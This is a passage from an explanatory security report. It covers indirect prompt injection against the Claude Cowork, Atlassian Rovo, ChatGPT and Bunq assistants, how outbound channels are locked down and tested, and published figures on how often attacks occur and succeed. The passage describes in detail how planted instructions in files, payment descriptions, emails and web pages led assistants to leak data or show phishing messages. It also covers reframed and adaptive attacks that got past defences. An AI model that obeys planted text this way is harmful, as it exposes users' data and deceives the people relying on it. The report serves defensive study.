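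Anthropic's fix checks the account as well as the domain. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes only API requests with the token that Anthropic issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, the kind of relay that EchoLeak used in Teams. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. A company that approves an outside file-sharing service can copy this fix only if the service lets it restrict traffic to its own accounts.

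Anthropic could have closed the route before Cowork existed, because the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found it in Claude's chat product and described it in *Claude Pirate* (2025) on his blog, Embrace The Red. The default network setting there, "Package managers only", also allowed access to Anthropic's API, despite its name. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then said on 30 October that this had been a mistake. Rehberger had recommended confining the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, which is essentially what Anthropic later built. Cowork still launched with the flaw. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

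Outbound restrictions are still useful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the instructions, Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the assistant can reach, such as blocking the outgoing request or access to the credentials file, would have stopped the attack.

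Cowork also has more than one way to contact the internet, and separate mechanisms control them. Code runs inside the virtual machine, and its traffic passes through the machine's network filter. Web fetches, according to Anthropic, run directly on the user's computer, where the application's permission system controls them. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from March 2026 warned that an organisation's network permissions did not apply to the web search tool, which owners had to turn off elsewhere. According to the change log in PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely*, on 29 May administrators gained control over which sites Cowork may fetch when it processes search results.

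### Atlassian Rovo: web search off, web requests still on

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep documents. It can also read data from third-party applications that an organisation connects to it. Atlassian turns it on by default for paying customers.

In February 2026 Atlassian let Rovo's custom agents search the web. In its announcement, *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents*, Atlassian promised that agents would "stay strictly internal" if an administrator disabled web search for the organisation. An administrator could reasonably have concluded that this setting stopped public pages from coming in and company data from going out.

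Customers found similar reassurance on Atlassian's forum. In *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, Colon (2026) answered with a plain no, arguing that Rovo treats malicious text in a file as data, not as commands. Colon is a "community champion", a recognised forum contributor who does not work for Atlassian, so the claim was not the company's, but a customer looking for an answer could easily have relied on it.

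PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported on 5 August 2026 that the setting removed Rovo's search tool but left the tool for opening search results. In the demonstration, a user uploads a ticket management guide containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of an attacker's web address and opens that address. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the server's log. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who returns to the chat sees only the suggested ticket updates.

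Rovo was vulnerable because it could open an address it had composed itself. Anthropic designed Claude's fetch tool to prevent this by opening only addresses that the user typed or that came from an earlier search or fetch, so Claude could not add private data to an address. In 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in this rule. Claude could follow links on a page it had already fetched, so he built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it opened. Willison reports that Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages.

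PromptArmor calls the Rovo attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that the victim still has to expose Rovo to the malicious content, which in the demonstration means uploading the file. PromptArmor says that a support ticket from outside could carry the same instructions, which would fit the term better, but it did not demonstrate this. The Hacker News also attributes the bypass of the web search setting only to PromptArmor, because nobody had independently reproduced it.

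By PromptArmor's account, Atlassian responded poorly. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published. Meanwhile, Atlassian dealt promptly with a different Rovo flaw, which let an attacker put a prompt into a link, much as in SearchLeak. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker's bug bounty record, shows that Atlassian accepted the report and paid $6,000. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July, but neither disclosure makes clear whether the fix affected instructions hidden in files.

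By December 2026, Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* described a more precise control with two settings. "Web access" sets whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search" sets whether it can search. Web search works only if web access is on. The web access setting looks like the switch that was missing in August, though Atlassian does not connect it with PromptArmor's report. Administrators who turned off only web search should also check web access.

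Atlassian warns that using the new setting to turn off web access may not block a connected tool. It does not say whether the setting stops Rovo from displaying images from outside servers. PromptArmor identified such images as a second possible route for data to leave, but did not demonstrate a full attack.

Similarly, blocking Rovo for one Jira application leaves Rovo's chat and search available as long as any other Jira application on the site still has it enabled, according to The Hacker News.

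### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a blunter approach. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that disables or limits features through which ChatGPT contacts the web and other services. It is meant to block the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves, and OpenAI does not present it as a cure for prompt injection.

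With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and cannot download files for analysis. Code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot access the network. Lockdown Mode also disables deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. On personal accounts, it also blocks live connections to outside services and any changes to data in connected apps when these conflict with its protections.

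Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful for research and for tasks on websites, and search results may be out of date or missing. Users can still upload files and generate images. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode and recommends it for those at higher risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

OpenAI first offered it in February 2026 to organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and to teachers. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Willison (2026) welcomed it because it blocks outbound channels deterministically, without relying on a model that an attacker could also deceive. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

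An organisation cannot tell which outbound channels are closed just from knowing that Lockdown Mode is on. In workspaces run by an administrator, the setting does not automatically disable every connected app. The administrator decides which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with personal accounts can also turn it off for a single chat.

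OpenAI acknowledges that instructions planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. It also does not guarantee that it will prevent every data theft. Data could still get out through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or undiscovered techniques.

Removing the ability to make live requests is still a stronger measure than approving some domains, because it leaves no approved service for an attacker to misuse. But it is cruder than data-flow rules, which can stop particular data from reaching particular recipients and let the rest through. OpenAI's announcement and help page are categorical but give no test results, and Microsoft's documentation of its code interpreter was just as categorical.

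### How to list the outbound channels

OpenAI's advice on apps ranks actions that change data by who could see the result, a criterion that also applies to assistants other than ChatGPT. If only trusted people can see the result, OpenAI rates the risk as medium. If an attacker might see it, or the administrator cannot tell, OpenAI advises against enabling the action. Commenting in a private project and on a public bug tracker may need the same permission in the same app, but only the public comment exposes data to strangers.

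Together with the failures in Cowork and Rovo, this suggests what to record about each channel:

- **The destination.** This is the server, mailbox, folder or page where the data arrives. Cowork's proxy checked nothing else.
- **Who controls the account there.** For Cowork, the answer was anyone with an Anthropic API key.
- **Who can read what arrives.** This can include people other than the account's owner, such as a contractor with access to a company's shared folder.
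- **Which test showed the restriction working.** Rovo's administrators had a setting and a promise about it, but PromptArmor's test contradicted the promise.

To find the channels, a team should list every tool the model can call, every place its code can run and everything the interface loads when it displays an answer. A settings page is not enough, because it shows only the channels that the vendor chose to make adjustable. The team should also check where data can go after it reaches its first destination. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user reads that inbox, images in the message could leak data when the user opened it. Willison notes that the leaked data could include OneDrive links that let the attacker download files without signing in.

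Here is how the entries might look for the products above. An administrator would add rows for every other channel in their own installation.

| Channel | Destination | Who controls the account | Who can read what arrives | Test of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork's code, January 2026 | Anthropic's API | Owner of the key in the request | The key's owner | Failed: PromptArmor uploaded a file |
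| Cowork's code, after the fix | Anthropic's API | The user, through the session token | The user and Anthropic | Anthropic describes the fix but gives no test |
| Rovo opening a page, web search off | Any web server | Whoever runs the server | Whoever can read its log | Failed: PromptArmor received tickets and documents |
| Rovo opening a page, web access off | None, if the setting works | Not applicable | Not applicable | Still to run |
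| ChatGPT browsing in Lockdown Mode | OpenAI's stored pages | OpenAI | OpenAI | Still to run |
| ChatGPT writing to an approved app | The document or record it changes | Depends on the app | Everyone with access to that item | Still to run |

To run the test, a tester places an invented record where the assistant can read it, tries to get the assistant to send it to a server or account they control, and checks whether it arrives. For Lockdown Mode, the tester could ask ChatGPT to open a newly created page on their own server. If a request from ChatGPT appears in the server's log, browsing is not limited to stored copies.

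A model's refusal can make an open channel look closed. Rehberger's attack on Claude worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because the visible API key made the request look suspicious. If he had tested only during that period, he might have concluded that the network restriction was working. Where the product allows it, testers should therefore send the request directly from the code environment or through the tool, without asking the model to cooperate. They should also run the test once with the restriction off. If the record still does not arrive, the test cannot show whether the restriction works.

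To test an allowlist, the tester should use an account outside the organisation at each approved service and try to send the record there. The tester should keep watching after the chat ends, since the files in ReLeak leaked up to eight minutes later. The team should date each result and repeat the test whenever the vendor adds a tool or changes a setting.

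## Bunq's banking assistant: an instruction inside a bank transfer

An attack on the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch online bank, did not have to get data past an outbound restriction, unlike the attacks on Copilot, Claude Cowork and Rovo. Blue41, a company from the Belgian university KU Leuven that sells software for monitoring AI agents, published the attack in April 2026. In a controlled test, Blue41 sent a customer two cents and wrote instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant answered with a phishing message, the kind of fake request criminals use to collect passwords.

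Bunq has about 20 million customers, and Bunq (2025) reports that its assistant, Finn, handles about 97% of support activity. The question Finn answers most often is how much the customer spent on groceries that month. Finn has to read the customer's payments to answer it, so an attacker can expect Finn to read payment records and doesn't need to prompt the customer to ask.

### What Blue41 showed

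*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's only action is to make the transfer. In the test, the assistant asked the customer to reauthenticate, as if the bank required it. Such a message can mention the customer's real payments, because the assistant has access to them.

The attacker needs only a way to address a payment to the customer, not malware or access to the customer's phone. According to Bunq's developer page *Payment*, a Bunq customer can pay someone by email address, phone number or account number.

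Bunq already had guardrails against injected instructions. Vissers and Van hamme show that a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence but had difficulty telling a more careful one from an ordinary payment description. Microsoft's classifiers had the same difficulty with the polite email used in EchoLeak.

The test did not show a theft, which would still have required the customer to believe the message, follow it and enter their details. When the article was discussed on the forum Hacker News in June, a reader objected that this was a lot to expect of a customer. tvissers (2026), evidently Vissers himself, agreed in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* that it was "not a one-click account takeover". He added that the customer need not ask about the attacker's payment, since any question that fetches recent transactions is enough. Blue41 gives no success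 rate and reports no real victim. It also has a commercial interest, as its article ends by offering its services to other banks.

It is unclear what Bunq changed. Vissers and Van hamme discussed four options with the bank: giving the assistant fewer fields that outsiders can write to, separating data from instructions, restricting links in answers, and monitoring for unusual output. They write that they and Bunq confirmed that the fix worked, but they don't say which options it included. Willison complained about this in the same discussion. The omission matters because a stranger can't use descriptions to steer the assistant if it no longer receives them, but might still be able to change the rest of the answer if Bunq only restricted links.

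By 11 June, readers were reporting that the article's URL led to Blue41's home page. In a later version, Blue41 calls the client "a leading European bank" and gives no more detail about the fix.

### Who can write each field

The sender of a bank transfer writes its description, and the sender can be anyone. The bank stores that description in its own transaction table, behind its access controls, and the customer has every right to read it. A threat model that assigns trust by location would therefore wrongly treat the description as trusted data.

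Trust in each field has to depend on who can write to it. The reference page for Bunq's *Payment* record lists the fields but not which of them Finn receives. The table covers the main fields for an incoming payment. Its entries on who controls the names and merchant data are partly inferred from how payments usually work, and a bank would need to check them.

| Field | Who decides the content | What it can hold | How to treat it |
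|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, time, payment type | The bank's software | Fixed formats | Trusted |
| Balance after the payment | The bank's software | A number | Trusted |
| Amount | The sender, by paying it | A number | Reliable as a number, though a stranger chose it |
| Sender's account number | The bank that issued it | A fixed format | Reliable as an identifier, but no evidence of honesty |
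| Sender's name | The sender or the sender's bank | Short text | Untrusted |
| Sender's profile picture | The sender | An image, which can contain words | Untrusted |
| Description | The sender | Up to 140 characters, or 9,000 between Bunq accounts | Untrusted |
| Merchant reference | The merchant | Text | Untrusted |
| Attachments | The sender, if also a Bunq customer | Whole files | Untrusted |

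One row of the database can thus hold both the bank's most reliable data and text from a stranger. The author of the description column also varies. Customers write the description for payments they make, but the collecting company writes it for a direct debit, where the money also leaves the customer's account. A rule that trusts descriptions on outgoing payments would let the company's text through. Even a description the customer enters may be a reference copied from a supplier's invoice.

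Length limits on a text field give less protection than they seem to. Blue41's planted text was 132 characters long by one forum reader's count, so it fitted within the 140 that European transfers allow. An attacker with a Bunq account has about 64 times as much room.

Limits on which characters a sender may use can fail too. In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), the security firm Positive Security tested the assistant of its own bank, which it does not name. The bank's web page ran any code in the assistant's answers instead of displaying it as text. European payment references exclude the characters that such code needs, but the model could rebuild the code from permitted characters. The researchers used the code only to read their own email address from the account. However, it ran inside the customer's logged-in session, where the bank's extra authentication step was the only remaining barrier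 to a payment.

To avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live bank, Positive Security's researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question, so they did not show that the attack would have worked with the transfers alone. The bank fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, two days after the report, and code in the assistant's answers now appears as plain text. That stops the code from running, but a misleading sentence would still reach the customer.

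A field's label also has to carry over to any text a model produces from that field. Bunq's head of machine learning engineering told The Stack, in an article produced with Amazon's cloud business, that Finn hands some searches to smaller models. One of these can search payments for a missing transaction and pass a short summary to the main model. If the smaller model read a stranger's description, the summary may repeat the stranger's instruction in different words, so it should count as untrusted even though the bank's own system generated it. Finn can also log in as the customer and act in the customer's name, according to the same interview. Blue41 did not demonstrate an unwanted action, but a threat model for an assistant with these abilities would have to include that risk.

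Once a team knows who writes each field, it can decide which fields a task needs. Blue41 advises banks to leave out the description unless the question requires it. A grocery total may need only the amounts and merchant category codes in Bunq's record, and ordinary software can add up the amounts. Other questions, such as which invoice a payment was for, do depend on the description. For these, one forum reader suggested giving the model only a placeholder, which the app would replace with the real text after the model had finished, so the customer would see the description without the model reading it. This would not work if the customer wanted the model to interpret or summarise the text.

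### Harm without a leak

Blocking the assistant's outbound traffic would not have stopped Blue41's attack, because the assistant showed the customer's data only to the customer. If the customer had then typed a password into an attacker's page, the customer's own browser would have sent it. In terms of Willison's trifecta, the attack needed private data only to make the message convincing, and it did not need the assistant to have an outbound channel.

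The attacker gained the assistant's credibility, because the text in its answer looked like a message from the bank. Most people would probably have ignored the same text if the app had shown it as a payment description, next to an unknown name and a sum of two cents.

People rarely notice when an assistant misleads them in this way. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% perceived the attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to delegation. People who have given an assistant a task check whether it is done, without asking whether it is safe as they would with an unexpected email.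 Participants had less to lose than they would with their own savings, so the figures may overstate how many bank customers would be fooled.

Banks encourage this trust. Bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), a press release promoting Finn, reports that 66% of those surveyed trusted their bank's AI more than a general chatbot, but it gives no sample size. A ruling by Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, is better evidence that customers act on what a bank's assistant tells them. In May 2025 a Bunq customer wanted to stop a direct debit, and the bank's chatbot suggested several options, including moving her balance to her savings account. She moved it, but the account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and she lacked full access to her money until August. Kifid rejected her claim for damages because the chatbot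 had mentioned the limit. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so Kifid did not have to consider who should bear the loss when an attacker has influenced the advice.

A threat model centred on exfiltration would leave out several harms of this kind:

- **Planted links.** The security company Permiso found that ChatGPT, when asked to summarise a web page, could display phishing links that the page's author had planted. The Hacker News reports that the attacker could also have the victim scan an image with a phone, which avoids the filters on a work computer. As eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out, the attacker does not have to break into ChatGPT. Permiso had earlier influenced Copilot's summaries through an email.
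- **Altered payment details.** Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, contributed a case to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and the attacker's planted text replaces the answer with a fraudulent one. The exercise dates from 2024, but an employee could still send a large payment to the wrong account without any data leaving the company.
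- **False or incomplete summaries.** An assistant might leave a suspicious payment out of a list or describe it as routine. In one example from Li and colleagues, a hidden note in a CV sways an assistant's advice on whom to hire.
- **Biased recommendations.** Microsoft found over 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, in buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. They tried to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source and favour it in later answers. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, but these were real companies and not researchers running a test.
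- **False signs of reliability.** MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers citations, document details and suggested next steps that an attacker has altered to make an answer look sound. A user who checks only that an answer cites a source would miss this.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls attacks that exploit this trust "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

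Preventing these harms requires controls on what the assistant shows its user. A bank can remove links to any site but its own, which would block a phishing link but not a phone number for a fake helpdesk. The app can copy payment details from a verified supplier record and display them separately, so that they never pass through the model. Summaries are harder to protect, because the user wants the model's own wording, but the app can at least show the underlying records beside the summary so that the user can check it quickly. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made checking easy, but that many security warnings increased people's trust in the assistant.

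Blue41 also recommends monitoring for changes in behaviour, such as unexpected links or missing information. It sells this monitoring, and the Bunq article includes no measurement of how well it works. Monitoring might well catch a link to an unfamiliar site, but it would be less likely to catch a wrong account number in an answer that otherwise looks normal. To test for that, a team has to plant a false detail in a field that outsiders can write and compare the assistant's answer with the correct record, because the server log that exposed the leak in Rovo would be empty.

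## How common the attacks are and how often they succeed

A risk register usually rates an attack by its likelihood and the harm it could do. For indirect prompt injection, the likelihood depends on how often hostile instructions reach an assistant and how often the assistant follows them. Researchers have measured both, though rarely in the same setting. The best counts of planted instructions come from public web pages, while most documented attacks on workplace assistants arrived in an email or a file.

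### Planted instructions on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find out how many websites contain instructions for AI systems. They processed about half of its October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to expand the list to 3,963 phrases.

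The search returned 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, because security articles and tutorials quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches with similar wording and page positions, labelled the groups, and examined unclear cases individually. They kept a match only if the text served as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

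Outsiders had written few of the instructions. Site operators had added 81%, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and a browser never displays. Another 18% were in material that third parties post on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220, on 127 pages, were in comments, forum posts and other visitor contributions. On an established site that an employee's assistant is likely to read, outsiders can usually post only listings and comments.

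Khodayari and Acharya also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. They then sorted the instructions by aim, and some had more than one.

| Aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not reuse this profile |
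| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority on its subject |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Most of these instructions target the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies, and many look like website owners' protests against those crawlers. An employee's assistant could still read one of the instructions by accident and return nonsense. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

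Khodayari and Acharya searched for phrases that tell a model to abandon its current task, so their finding that 99% of the instructions do this is weak evidence about attacks with other wording. They advise defenders to look for such orders first, but their own search would probably have missed the politely worded email in EchoLeak. They describe their count as a lower bound, since it also misses instructions in images, many instructions in languages other than English, and instructions on pages that require a login or show the planted text only to AI agents.

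How often an assistant encounters planted instructions depends on which pages it reads. They were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common outside the top 100,000. Even among popular sites, job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, so a recruiter's assistant may encounter more of them than an accountant's. An attacker can also send a victim a link to a page that no crawler has visited.

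In April 2026, Google reported a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots. Its analysts searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and the analysts saw little sign that attackers were reusing methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

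### Criminal tools and phishing emails

In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that researchers at an email security company had found criminals on closed forums advertising tools for planting instructions. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant asked about the week's meetings might read it.

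An advertisement for a tool shows only that someone hopes to sell it. Proofpoint questions whether an assistant would process the text that one tool hides in a PDF. Its researchers had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. They suggest that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

In October, Barracuda, another email security vendor, described phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. The sample described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation, and it offered a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a request for login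 details. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, which might lead someone who had ignored it to go back to it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority to its summary, which would tell the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Blue41 demonstrated the same kind of harm at Bunq, where no data leaked either, but Barracuda presents its case as a real criminal attempt. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

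Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text in an email may never reach the model, depending on how the assistant's software extracts and prepares the message. A count of emails with hidden text therefore measures attempts, some of which could not have worked on a given product.

Text flagged as prompt injection may not be meant for an assistant. Microsoft's security team built a search for instructions written in invisible characters, a technique called ASCII smuggling. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day. The senders were using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe this change of use in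 *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. A security team that only counted detections would have mistaken these phishing emails for a sixtyfold surge in prompt injection.

In another set of phishing emails, the hidden text did address an AI system, the email filter. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reported this in May 2026, based on research by the vendor Sublime Security. The scammers wanted the filter to classify their messages as safe. If they succeed, more phishing reaches employees, but the attack doesn't have to involve an employee's assistant.

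Confirmed thefts are much rarer than attempts. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), an article by the security vendor Darktrace, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful. Researchers knew of no victims of EchoLeak or ReLeak when they published. Some thefts have probably gone unnoticed because they leave nothing unusual in an access log. But security vendors have good reason to publicise a large theft, so the small number of published examples is some evidence that large thefts were still uncommon.

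Attempts to influence an assistant's answers are better documented than attempts to steal data. They include the hidden prompts that Microsoft traced to 31 companies and the 1,521 promotional instructions on the web. A threat model should therefore rate the likelihood of a manipulated answer separately from that of a leak.

### How often an assistant follows the instructions

Most instructions that people have planted on the web fail. Khodayari and Acharya took 100 of them, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source models in 0.6%.

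The format also affected the result. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when the software passed on only the page's text, compared with 1.1% when they received its code as well. The code can show that a passage is invisible to human readers, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before an email reaches an AI system. This is good advice if the software removes the hidden words themselves, but removing only the formatting that hides them may make an attack more likely to succeed.

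Rates were lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those trials failed, largely because the input was too long for some models. In six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

These rates apply to crude instructions that nobody had adapted to the models under test. Adapted attacks can succeed far more often, as NIST showed in January 2025. Its testers used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent works with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced several times. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases against the same agent.

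*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest among human attackers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The 12 included Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses to mark outside text.

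Some of these attackers could make many attempts and see how the model responded to each. A stranger who emails a company's assistant sees none of its answers, which makes the attack harder. But the stranger can practise on another copy of the product, as Aim Labs and Cato did with Copilot, and then send only the version that worked.

*The Framing Gap* examines how much the wording matters. An agent was given an invented secret, told to send it only to one trusted server, and then asked to summarise a web page. Each test was run once with a clean page and once with a page containing planted instructions. It counted as a successful attack only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the other. All the tools were dummies that recorded what the agent tried to do.

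The table shows the leak rate for six models. The "overt" column covers ten familiar kinds of attack. The "reframed" column covers eight versions of a single kind of attack, most of which present the leak as a routine part of the task.

| Model | Overt attacks | Reframed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
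| Gemma 2, 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and the others are small, so these rates should not go into a risk assessment for a current product. The gap between the columns is the more useful result, and a test with only overt attacks would not have shown it.

Leak rates can vary widely with the wording of the request. When the experimenters wrote five paraphrases of one successful request, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random had a 96% chance of including one that worked. That estimate rests on only five wordings, but it illustrates why an average understates what a persistent attacker can do.

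Inventing an effective attack was harder than rewording one. The experimenters wrote 13 new pages, each with a different pretext for including the secret, and all 130 trials failed. When they put some of the same pretexts into a page that had already worked, up to 60% of trials succeeded. A working page is therefore worth copying, and customers of the $150 tools may be hoping to get one.

The developer's standing instructions gave little protection unless they were very broad. GPT-4o leaked in 31.9% of reframed trials with the rule against disclosure and 38.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that listed specific forbidden actions and also banned sending the secret "in any form" reduced leaks to zero, but without that phrase the leak rate was 48.8%. Restricting where the agent could send data was more dependable because it worked whatever the attacker wrote.

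### What training achieves

Developers argue, with evidence, that training makes attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic exposes Claude to planted instructions during training and rewards it for refusing them. Google has trained Gemini on simulated attacks, and OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent so it can train the agent against them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison with its rivals' models. The security company Gray Swan ran the test, using only attacks it considered strong. The figures show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within one, ten or a hundred attempts.

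| Model, with extended reasoning | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so these rates no longer describe their leading products. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and they favoured its own model. The results still support the developers' argument, because a single strong attack succeeded less than half as often on Opus 4.5 as on either rival. For its browser extension, which adds further safeguards to the model, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

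The table also shows the advantage shrinking quickly with repeated attempts. A single strong attempt on Opus 4.5 failed about 95% of the time, but an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded more than half the time. The first column alone could mislead a buyer into thinking the problem is nearly solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can remove the risk completely.

Training can also stop the attacks it covers but fail against others. *The Framing Gap* tests SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text. The trained model resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained version obeyed it every time. Against reframed attacks, the trained model leaked in 32.5% of trials and the untrained one in 21.2%. That difference is within the variation between runs, so it does not show that training made the model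 worse, but there was no sign of improvement. SecAlign's developers did not design it for agents that call tools, which may partly explain the failure.

Finished products may resist attacks better than the models inside them. The experimenters tried several of the same attacks on ChatGPT, and all 48 valid attempts failed, although some of those attacks had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They could not tell whether the protection came from a different model, a filter, stricter instructions or something else. They also tested only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's answer, not whether ChatGPT would send it through a connected service. An organisation should test the product it uses, with its own tools connected, rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

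Lowering the success rate still helps, because it makes mass attacks less profitable and an attacker who needs many attempts is more likely to be noticed. It helps less against an attacker who wants one particular company's data and is prepared to keep trying.

### Why a scanner missed the instructions in Grok

A scanner that checks incoming text can work very well on attacks it can read. In *The Framing Gap*, a second model that only looked for requests to disclose a secret caught all 80 reframed attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. Its instructions described the behaviour to look for, so this is close to the best result one could expect.

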